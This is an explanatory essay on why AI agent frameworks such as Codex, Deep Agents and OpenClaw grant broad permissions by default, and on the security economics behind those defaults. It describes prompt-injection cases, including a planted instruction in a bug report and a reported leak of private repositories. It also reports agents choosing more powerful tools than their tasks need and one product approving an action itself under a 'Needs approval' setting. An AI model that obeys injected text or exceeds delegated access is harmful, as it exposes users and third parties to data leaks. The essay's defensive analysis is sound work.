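# Why AI agent frameworks default to broad permissions, and what would change it

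## What permissions an AI agent has and why defaults matter

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and other software to carry them out. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is any function the model can request, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to the tools and runs the loop. Some frameworks are libraries for developers, and others are finished products, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

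An agent's permissions are everything its software, credentials and environment allow it to do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as "a particular form of allowed access", and gives reading as opposed to writing as an example. A default is the setting that applies when the user or developer changes nothing, and a permissive default allows an action unless someone has restricted it. Defaults matter because they are the entire permission policy for anyone who installs an agent and starts using it straight away.

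### How an agent acts

Suppose an online shop puts the wrong date on orders placed on the last day of the month, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The framework first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex builds this prompt from the developer's request, general instructions, a list of the available tools and some facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run the shop's tests and report the output.

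At this point the model has only produced text that names a tool and its arguments, and nothing has happened on the developer's computer. The framework can run the command, refuse it, or pause for the developer's approval. If it runs the command, it adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model may then output a call to open the file with the date code, then one to edit it, then one to run the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, such as a note that the tests pass. Bolin points out that a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

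Every effect an agent has on the outside world passes through ordinary program code, which can contain a check. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that this check should happen when the agent calls a tool. The system would compare each action with what the user delegated, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. The framework's maker decides whether to include such a check and what it allows by default.

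### Four settings that fix an agent's reach

The first setting is the list of tools. To fix the date bug, an agent needs to read files, edit them and run tests, and a framework could offer exactly those three functions. Codex instead includes a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. This is convenient, since developers do most of their work through such commands, but it makes the list of tools a weak limit because the shell tool alone can do nearly everything the developer's own account can.

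Many services accept a token, which lets software act on an account without a password. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where developers keep their code in projects called repositories. If the developer supplies an older type of token with the broad "repo" scope, it gives the agent access to roughly 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and all of them work on any repository that the developer's account can reach. For a developer with 30 repositories, that makes roughly 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, while summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two, both read-only. GitHub also offers a newer type of token that the developer can limit to read-only access to one repository.

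The framework can also show an approval prompt before it edits a file or uploads the fix, so that the developer can allow or refuse that action. Reading these prompts takes a lot of attention in a task with hundreds of tool calls, and people who see many of them tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

The last setting is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. In the example, a sandbox might let the agent change files in the shop's folder and block everything else, including the internet. But according to Bolin's account from January 2026, Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. An agent whose shell can't reach the network could therefore still upload code through a GitHub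 tool that has a broad token.

Written instructions to the model are a much weaker control than any of these. Many agents come with text files containing instructions to be careful with private data or to ask before deleting anything. Pirch and colleagues note that such guidance works only through the model, so text the model reads later can override it. A token without write access blocks writes regardless of what the model has read.

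### Least privilege and prompt injection

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the standard advice on permissions. Under their principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A permissive default contradicts the second principle and usually violates the first.

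Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a program with one fixed job. The agent that fixes the date bug needs to write to one repository. The developer's next request may be a summary, which requires no write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Needs can also change within a task, such as when the agent finds that the bug is in a shared library kept elsewhere. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that any fixed set of permissions wide enough for everything an agent might do will often exceed what a particular task requires. The alternative is to start with narrow permissions and have the agent request each extension, which brings back the approval prompts.

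Excess permissions matter partly because agents don't always do only what their users ask. They can make mistakes, and they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. In this example, a stranger could file the bug report about the date problem and include a sentence telling the agent to copy the shop's customer records to a public page. The model receives the developer's request and the stranger's sentence as text in the same prompt, and it has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from data.

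Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented the attack. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, since the attacker has no access of their own and uses the user's. On this view, the agent's permissions limit the damage an attack can do. Better model training may make an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not change that limit.

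### Excess permission before AI agents

Computer systems granted more permissions than people used long before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much privilege, and that identities in one company's analysis of cloud systems used 1% of their permissions. Both figures are evidence of excess permissions, although neither measures exactly what it seems to.

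The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. The researchers examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and counted a workflow as overprivileged if it could write to the repository. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default. Developers could restrict this access by adding a "permissions" line to the workflow's file, but only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had one. The 99.8% is therefore roughly the share of workflows whose developers left the default unchanged.

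Those people had some excuse, because GitHub (2021) introduced the setting in April of that year and the researchers drew their list of repositories from activity up to July. The same release let administrators restrict a whole repository or organisation, which would not show up in the workflow files. The sample also leaned towards repositories whose workflows post or change something on GitHub, so some of the workflows needed write access. The study does show that the permissive default was a choice, since GitLab, a rival service, did not let the equivalent scripts write to the code unless a developer set up a key for the purpose.

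In February 2023, GitHub agreed that its own default was "too permissive" and made tokens read-only for new organisations and new personal repositories (GitHub, 2023). Existing ones kept the old default until someone changed the setting.

The 1% figure for cloud permissions comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and promotes a Microsoft product for finding unused permissions. An identity is any account, whether it belongs to a person or to software, and the software accounts outnumbered the human ones ten to one. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Abandoned accounts must be a large part of why the average is so low, and Microsoft doesn't say how it calculated that average. Some permissions also exist for rare emergencies, so 90 days without use doesn't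 prove that a permission is useless. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share in use at 2%. The exact number deserves little weight, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for there to be no excess permissions.

Most of this surplus did no visible harm, because the people and scripts that held it never used it. Agents may be more likely to use theirs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with lower privileges would have been enough. Six of the 11 chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

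### Why defaults persist

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes three reasons people keep defaults. Keeping a default is easier than switching. A default also looks like a recommendation from whoever set it, and a developer may reasonably assume that the maker of a framework knows which settings are sensible. And people are reluctant to give up something they already have, which for an agent's user would mean abilities that already work. A further reason, and perhaps the most obvious one for software, is that people don't think about changing a setting they have never seen.

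In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By a common conversion, an effect of this size means that if half of people would otherwise pick an option, about 77% pick it when it is the default. Results varied a good deal. Defaults worked better in consumer settings than in environmental ones, and better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found a negative one.

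The average of 0.68 is probably too high. A default is a kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43. In 2022, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and got 0.04. With an effect that small, the 50% in the example would rise to about 52%. The corrected estimate is a good reason not to rely on 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect, because it averages them with reminders, labels and other nudges that may do much less.

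GitHub provides better evidence on software permissions, because researchers can read the settings directly from the files. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows in a small sample of roughly 380 still had no permissions line, four years after GitHub introduced it. This is the share of workflows whose developers left the decision to GitHub or an administrator, not the share that can write. The study treats write access as GitHub's default, but that has not been true of most new repositories since 2023. Most of the problems in the sample were omissions, and serious active mistakes, such as exposing a secret, were rare at around 5%.

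None of this shows whether developers kept the default because they didn't notice it, because changing it took effort, or because they trusted it. Some may have looked at the default and been content with it. The reason makes no difference to the repository's security.

### What users can set

A default also matters more when the alternatives are poor. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 to see what control users had. They set up each agent in a clean environment, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder where the product allowed that, tested each permission setting, and then tried to revoke that access.

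| Agent | What the user could choose | What Michael and Roesner ran into |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action | No way to approve in advance or switch the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing, for its remote browser | The agent opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", the software sometimes approved an action itself |
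| Claude Cowork | Approve access to a folder, or deletion of files in it | Old sessions kept their access, and the app had no way to revoke it |
| Codex | Approve actions, or turn on automated review | Automated review applied to every tool in the session |

Four of the five agents asked the user for permission at least some of the time, and Claude and Codex did so by default. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which freely took actions in its remote browser that the chat mode needed permission to take. Large companies do sell agents that ask first, so general complaints about permissive agents don't apply to all of them.

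The Claude result is the most troubling because the setting did not match its label. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log listed the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's maker. A draft is minor, but a user who had chosen the stricter setting had no way to learn that it had exceptions, and could turn them off only by blocking the tool entirely.

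Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and found far more variety among them. Six let the user write rules in plain language. Five predicted the right permissions from the task without asking the user for anything. Twelve enforced their rules by fixed means, such as ordinary program code or a direct question to the user, instead of having a second language model judge each action. No system combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules and fixed enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial products allowed.

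They give an example of why no single rule set by a framework's maker can suit every user. A framework might let an agent send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. That would frustrate a customer who books through a specialist travel agency, and it would still share too much for someone who never wants an agent to send a passport number. In the commercial products, a user with needs like these could mostly choose between answering frequent prompts and handing the decision to an automated reviewer.

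## Why permissive defaults pay: the economics of security

The maker of an agent framework chooses its defaults, but other people suffer much of the harm when those defaults fail. Security economics, which studies decisions of this kind, took shape after Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson argued that bad incentives were at least as much to blame for insecure systems as technical weaknesses. Many engineers at the time thought the solution was better technology, such as stronger access controls and intrusion detection.

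### Cash machines and the burden of proof

Anderson's first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, even though the rule seemed to favor them. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else bears the losses from their mistakes.

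The comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks differed in other ways besides the burden of proof, so it can't establish what caused the fraud. It does show that a large security budget doesn't guarantee security.

Anderson and Moore draw on an old rule from legal theory that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Later rules on card fraud apply the same idea. For cash machines, that party is fairly clearly the bank, because only the bank can redesign the machine or check its records. It is less clear for AI agents. The framework's maker can change a default for every user at once, while the deployer, the person or firm running the agent, knows what the task requires and which data is sensitive. A stranger whose records the agent leaks cannot prevent the leak.

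### Speed, developers and lock-in

Anderson begins explaining weak security in software platforms with how information markets work. A product often becomes more valuable as more people use it (a network effect). The first copy of a program may cost millions to make, but further copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone would drive the price towards zero. Customers who have built their work around one product also find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to produce one dominant firm, and a company that arrives late with a more secure product may find few customers left to win. Anderson quotes the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational.

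A platform also needs other people's software. Developers wrote for the PC before the Mac once they expected the PC to sell better, and the larger choice of programs then drew more customers. Security makes it harder to attract developers, because a program that must work within tight permissions takes longer to write and fails in more ways. Anderson concluded that mandatory security "would subtract value" by making developers' work harder.

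His evidence was Windows 95 and 98, which came with little or no security support, and Windows NT. NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications either ran with an administrator's privileges or needed dangerously powerful services switched on. A coding agent that can do everything its developer's account can do is much like those applications.

Anderson and Moore also predict that platform companies will neglect security while they build their market, then add too much once they dominate it, in order to lock customers in. Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) describes a milder version, in which Microsoft invested so heavily in the security of Windows that it delayed Windows Vista, without any threat of liability. Moore concedes that the spending was easier for a company that already dominated its market. Still, the episode suggests that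 software companies can become careful without being forced to by law.

The argument about developers applies to agent frameworks better than the argument about lock-in. A framework becomes more useful with every tool that others connect to it, and a tool that works at the first attempt is more attractive than one that needs an hour of configuration. But many frameworks are free, and a developer can often move a small project from one to another without much trouble. A dominant position is therefore less secure, and a framework can more easily lose a user over an annoying permission prompt.

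### What buyers can't see

Better security would still pay if buyers rewarded it. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to explain why they often don't. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on sale, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

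Software buyers likewise have no good reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and the vendor has little reason to invest in it. Anderson and Moore point out that the vendor often doesn't know how secure its software is either, which makes the problem worse than in Akerlof's example.

Defaults are easier to inspect than flaws in code. A buyer can install a framework and see whether it asks for permission before running a command. It is much harder to find out how often a permissive default leads to losses, or how large they are likely to be. Even visible settings can be misleading, as when Claude's software approved actions itself under the label "Needs approval".

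Buyers could learn from an outside evaluation what they can't find out for themselves, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor pays the evaluator. Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them, although disputed cases are not a fair sample. Moore notes that some certified "tamper-proof" devices for entering card PINs were vulnerable to well-placed paper clips.

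*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. Each of 330 participants faced 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether a photograph showed skin cancer. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

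People who saw only the systems' names picked bad ones about as often as they would have by chance, and they learned little over the 30 rounds. Other groups also saw each system's accuracy in tests, which was enough to identify two-thirds of the bad systems. This label added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad and about 0.8 when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A final group also faced nine bad systems but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they had enough information to identify the good system every time.

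The experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument, since prices were fixed and no seller could leave the market. It also concerns accuracy, not security. Learning from experience is probably even harder for permissions, because participants found out after every round whether the answer was right, whereas someone with a permissive agent may go years without an incident and conclude that the default is safe.

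Sometimes the buyer is itself an agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is reviewing a contract and delegates one part to another agent from a public directory. The second agent advertises the right skill, but runs on a cheaper model and returns a well-written summary that is wrong. The first agent cannot check the second agent's reliability in advance, and puts the summary in the final document.

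### Costs that fall on strangers

Even perfectly informed buyers may ignore an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machines but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines attacking Amazon or Microsoft. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

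Varian proposed charging network operators for the attacks that came from their networks. Individual customers had little reason to install protection, but an operator charged the full cost would have reason to press them to install it or to include it in the subscription.

Agents can do similar damage to outsiders. When prompt injection succeeds against an online shop's agent, the shop's customers may suffer much of the harm, although they chose neither the framework nor the token that gave the agent access to their data.

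Varian also showed that when a system is only as secure as its weakest part, even a careful firm has little reason to protect its own part if it expects others to neglect theirs. A city wall on which each family guards one stretch is such a system, and so is an agent connected to a dozen tools from different makers.

### A simple model of the vendor's choice

A simple example with invented figures illustrates how these incentives combine. Suppose a vendor can ship an agent framework with either a permissive or a restrictive default. The restrictive default prevents an expected loss of $100 per user per year, such as a 1% annual chance of a $10,000 incident. It costs each user $40 a year in friction, meaning time spent on prompts, configuration and blocked work. Society therefore gains a net $60 per user per year.

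The vendor's calculation is different. Suppose the restriction drives away 5% of users, and each is worth $200 a year to the vendor. That is a cost of $10 per user. In return, the vendor saves only the part of the $100 loss that it would have paid itself. If this liability share is s, the vendor restricts only when

s × $100 > 5% × $200, or s > 10%.

The 5% depends heavily on what rivals do. If a competitor offers the same abilities without the interruptions, perhaps 20% of users will leave, which raises the threshold to 40%. If more than half leave, restricting permissions costs the vendor over $100 per user, and it wouldn't do so even if it were liable for the entire loss. This favors rules that bind all vendors at once, since users who dislike the restriction would then have fewer alternatives.

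Whether better information would help depends on how the loss is divided. Under the table's assumptions, the vendor bears only $2 of the loss, below the $10 it would take to change its decision.

| Situation | User's loss | Third parties' loss | Friction | Informed user's gain from restriction | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear most of the loss | $58 | $40 | $40 | $18 | $60 |
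| Third parties bear most of the loss | $28 | $70 | $40 | −$12 | $60 |
| Restriction causes heavy friction | $58 | $40 | $150 | −$92 | −$50 |

When users bear $58 of the loss, the vendor can profit from the permissive default only because users don't understand the risk. If they did, they would prefer the restrictive version and pay up to $18 more for it, so information alone could fix this market. Third parties would also benefit, even if neither users nor the vendor considered them.

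When third parties bear $70 of the loss, even a well-informed user would turn the restriction off, because it would cost them $40 and save them only $28. In principle the third parties could pay users to keep it on, but they usually don't know they are affected until after the incident. The remaining options are liability and a legal requirement. Liability could fall on the vendor or the user. A user who had to compensate everyone else in full would have $98 at stake. A law that covered only the default setting would help less because users could still change it, though many people never change a default.

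If friction costs $150, the permissive default is efficient. Moore makes the same point about online banking. Society could eliminate online fraud by abandoning online banking, but would lose more than it saved, so the optimal level of insecurity is above zero. High friction is quite plausible for an agent that stops for approval at every tool call.

Liability can do harm in such a case. If the number of users who leave rises in proportion to the friction, the restriction would cost the vendor $37.50 per user. A vendor liable for more than 37.5% of the losses would then impose it, even though society would be $50 per user worse off. This happens because the vendor bears only part of the users' inconvenience.

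The model also has only two settings. A well-designed sandbox might prevent most of the loss with few interruptions, which would make a restrictive default easier to sell even if the law didn't change.

### Rules, liability, disclosure and insurance

Moore compared several policies that could change these incentives. Safety regulation sets requirements before anything goes wrong, and liability makes the responsible party pay afterwards. Legal scholars have found that the two work best together. But regulation works badly when the regulator doesn't know how large the harm is or what the minimum standard should be, and liability works badly when some offenders escape it or can't pay in full. Moore thought all of these problems were common in cybersecurity.

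He opposed blanket liability for software flaws. He argued that it would slow innovation and discourage volunteers who write free software, and that it wouldn't produce flawless programs, since even responsible companies miss bugs. This last objection is much weaker for defaults, because a vendor that can't prevent every bug can still decide whether its agent asks before deleting a folder. The objection about volunteers is still serious, because several popular agent frameworks are free, open-source projects.

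Disclosure is a lighter intervention. By 2010, 44 American states required organisations to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without permission. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared fraud rates before and after different states adopted these laws, and Moore reports that they found a small but statistically significant reduction. But he warns that correcting an imbalance of information won't necessarily solve a problem that involves externalities. The case in which third parties bear $70 is such a problem.

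Insurers could in theory charge less to firms that restrict their agents, which would put a price on a bad default. But cyber-insurance had been disappointing when Moore wrote. A 2002 forecast put the market at $2.5 billion by 2005, but in 2008 it was only a fifth of that size. Insurers found it hard to assess a customer's security, so they mostly set premiums by criteria such as firm size. They also feared that a flaw in a widely used product could produce claims from many customers at once. A popular agent framework with a dangerous default would create the same kind of risk.

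The law can also hold an intermediary responsible for someone else's wrongdoing. This makes most sense when the wrongdoer is out of reach and the intermediary is well placed to prevent the harm. Someone who hides malicious instructions in a bug report is often impossible to find. The law could instead hold the framework's maker, the deployer or the service that issued the agent's token responsible, but each can blame the other two.

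### Economic models of AI safety from 2026

Most of the 2026 papers on AI companies' safety incentives are theoretical. They prove what firms would do under certain assumptions, which is useful for checking an argument but isn't evidence of what firms actually do.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier of an AI model and several competing businesses that use it. The supplier chooses how much to invest in safety and negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then make safety investments of their own and compete for customers. Each business has a cost per unit of output of

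c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data the supplier collects, and k is the amount the business adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the supplier's data transfers to the business's own tasks. The first term, a, is the cost of production plus any accident costs that remain however much the firms invest. The second term is the cost of accidents that more data can prevent, where b sets the size of that cost and β sets how quickly it falls as the data grows.

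In this model the supplier may invest too little in safety, because its work benefits every business but it earns only part of that benefit in fees. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety investment, but a very strict one can drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy's result on liability seems to contradict the 10% threshold in the simple model. If a regulator only divides existing liability differently between the supplier and the businesses, safety doesn't change. The supplier raises its fees to cover its new costs, and everyone's profits stay the same. Additional liability can raise or lower safety. It gives firms a reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what they gain from investing. The second effect is larger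 if most of the added cost comes from accidents that investment can't prevent.

The two models give different results because the businesses in Tsoy's model know what accidents cost and bargain accordingly. If users in the simple model were also informed, they and the vendor could compare the $40 of friction with their combined loss, which is $60 when users bear most of the harm and $30 when third parties do. Shifting part of that loss between them would change only the price. The vendor's own share therefore matters mainly when users can't see the risk, or when the liability covers harm to third parties that neither side was paying for. This qualification is useful for drafting liability rules, although Tsoy's model concerns training data, not permissions, and assumes identical businesses and perfect enforcement.

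Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account on an online platform. If the user decides, the agent's maker gets only part of the benefit of reducing risks to others, so it invests too little in safety. If the platform decides, it can wait until the user and the agent's maker have put work into the connection, then block the agent or demand a share of the gains. The user and the maker can foresee this, so they invest less from the start. A restriction can therefore protect a platform's business as well as its users, much as Anderson and Moore predicted for mature platforms. Zhang and Xu favour guaranteed access for agents that pass a certification. This policy performs well in their simulations, which they present as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute.

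In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that computing power keeps making it cheaper to have an agent do a task, while checking the result still takes human time. As the gap between these two costs grows, firms find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody has verified, and part of the risk falls on others. They recommend liability rules that make firms bear this risk. Their argument also implies that if restrictions depend on human approval, friction rises with the amount of work agents do instead of staying fixed at $40. As friction rises, the permissive default is more likely to be efficient.

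Measurements are much scarcer. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues provides some, but for buyers, not vendors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, concludes that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. It also finds limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term. None of these works measures how many users a vendor loses by restricting an agent's permissions, the figure on which the vendor's decision depends.

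### What would count against this explanation

A theory that predicts too little security in young platforms and too much in mature ones could be made to fit almost any evidence, so it needs tests that could prove it wrong. For example, a vendor could tighten its default and publish what happened to its user numbers. If hardly anyone left, permissive defaults would look more like habit or a misjudgment of customers than a sound commercial decision. GitHub's move to read-only tokens would be a good case to study if the company published figures on whether new users minded.

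Companies that build agents for their own staff provide another test, because they have no customers to lose and bear more of the losses than a vendor does. If they grant the same broad permissions as commercial products, either the permissions are worth the risk or the companies don't understand it. A court ruling or contract that moved a large share of third parties' losses onto vendors would test the claim about liability. If defaults stayed the same afterwards, the claim would be doubtful.

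Some existing evidence already fits the theory poorly. Claude and Codex ask for permission by default, even though it is unclear how far the law would hold their makers liable for an agent's mistakes. It is plausible that their users want the prompts, or that a serious incident may damage the makers' reputations enough to hurt them more than losing some users would. But if reputation explains why some vendors are careful, the theory isn't worth much unless it also explains why reputation doesn't restrain the careless ones.

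A rival explanation is that vendors don't yet know what to restrict. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, describe a model by Böhme and Moore in which a single firm faces many possible attacks and is unsure which is easiest to carry out. Even though the firm bears all of its own losses, it can be rational to protect little at first, wait for an attack, and then fix whatever failed. Something similar happened to British banks when they introduced PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but thieves used cloned cards in foreign cash machines, and losses from purchases made without the card present were much higher than forecast. Moore and Anderson consider uncertainty just as powerful an explanation for weak security as externalities.

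The timing of changes could help show whether uncertainty or incentives are the main reason for permissive defaults. If it is uncertainty, we would expect vendors to tighten defaults soon after an attack reveals a dangerous permission, no matter who suffered the damage. If it is incentives, we would expect them to respond mostly to incidents that cost them money or upset an important customer, and to change very little after incidents that harm only outsiders.

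## Deep Agents and OpenClaw: frameworks that act without asking

Deep Agents and OpenClaw are free, open-source agent frameworks that, by default, carry out the model's tool calls without asking for approval. Deep Agents is a library that developers use to build their own agents, while OpenClaw is a finished assistant that people install and message like a contact. People who install an assistant may not know that they have security decisions to make, whereas developers who choose a library expect to make some.

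### Deep Agents and its file rule

Deep Agents is a framework published by LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models. A developer can create a working agent with a few lines of code that name a model and give it instructions. The agent comes with tools for planning, reading and editing files, and handing subtasks to other agents, and the developer can add more.

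LangChain calls its security policy "trust the LLM", meaning that the agent can do anything its tools allow. The name is a little misleading, because LangChain tells developers to set limits in the tools or the sandbox and not to expect the model to limit its own actions. This is sound advice, since prompt injection can override written instructions.

For files, the developer can write a list of permission rules. As LangChain explains, each rule names an operation (reading, writing or both), a set of paths, and whether to allow or deny. The framework works down the list and applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, it allows the operation. Suppose a developer wants to keep an agent inside a folder called /workspace, and writes rules that cover both reading and writing:

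| Rules, in order | Edit a file in /workspace | Read a password file elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow /workspace | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow /workspace, then deny everything | Allowed | Refused |
| Deny everything, then allow /workspace | Refused | Refused |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make. An allow rule does nothing unless a later rule would have denied the same operation, but a developer could reasonably think that allowing one folder excludes the others. The mistake is also hard to notice because the agent still does its job. In the last row, the agent fails at once, so the developer will find the problem within minutes.

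Even a correct list of rules covers only the built-in file tools, so an agent that also has a shell can open the same files with a command. Approval prompts are optional too. The developer has to name each tool that should wait for a person's approval, such as the one that edits files.

How much this permissive rule matters depends on where the agent works. LangChain lets the developer keep the agent's files in temporary storage that lasts for one conversation, where unrestricted access can do little harm. The developer can also connect the agent to the computer's real disk, to a shell in an isolated sandbox, or to a shell that runs directly on the host, where the risk is serious.

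There is a good argument for leaving these choices to the developer, who can know what LangChain can't: whether an agent is supposed to edit payroll records or summarise recipes. A library that refused every file operation until someone wrote a policy would also fail on the first attempt, when a developer is most likely to try a rival.

But this argument is about who should write the rules, not what should happen when no rule applies. A check inside a tool can refuse by default as easily as it can allow. LangChain could, for example, allow everything until a developer writes some rules, then refuse any operation they don't cover. That would catch the mistake in the second row without slowing anyone's first experiment, although it would break existing agents that rely on the current behaviour. Relying on developers to add the restriction themselves is risky, given how few changed GitHub's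 default for workflows.

People who use the finished application know even less. They can't see the rules or where the agent runs, and they may never learn that it uses Deep Agents. They can put pressure on LangChain only through the developer, who also can't easily tell how often the default leads to losses.

### OpenClaw's single trusted operator

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace it to Clawdbot, a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It took its present name on 29 January 2026, gained 60,000 GitHub stars within four days, and had more than 360,000 by late April. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so these figures measure attention better than use.

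OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that receives messages, holds the credentials and passes the model's tool calls to the computer. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, one gateway should serve one person, or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent can direct it to use its tools, so two people who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

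OpenClaw's agent can run shell commands on the owner's computer without an approval prompt. OpenClaw describes this default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is also off until the owner configures it. Once it is on, the standard sandbox runs commands in a container, an isolated package of software, with no network access and a main file system they can't change, so they can't download files or install programs.

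The case for acting without prompts is stronger for OpenClaw than for most software. Steinberger's idea was to let people control a computer by texting it from their phones, and a prompt on the computer's screen would stop the work until they got home. An owner who runs OpenClaw on a spare machine, with accounts made for it, also bears most of the loss if something goes wrong and may have little to lose. The permissive default is probably efficient for that owner.

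The argument for this default is less convincing when someone connects the assistant to an ordinary email account. The inbox contains messages and documents from other people, who had no part in choosing the default, and the agent can write to all of them. It has also become easier to get approval from an absent owner. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes approval prompts that arrive in Slack, Telegram or iMessage.

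### How the command default developed

Older documentation made OpenClaw sound stricter. A copy of its *Exec Approvals* compared approvals to a "safety interlock", and an early list of settings said commands ran in the sandbox by default. But sandboxing itself was off by default, and in version 2026.2.25, commands meant for the sandbox ran directly on the host unless someone had enabled sandboxing. An owner who read only the name of the setting would have thought the agent was contained.

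By 17 April 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* stated that running commands without approval "is now the default host behavior". OpenClaw calls this YOLO ("you only live once") mode. The word "now" suggests a change, but the change may have had little practical effect because many commands were already running on the host. The newer wording was more accurate. Later versions also fixed the misleading setting, and a command explicitly sent to a missing sandbox now fails instead of running on the host.

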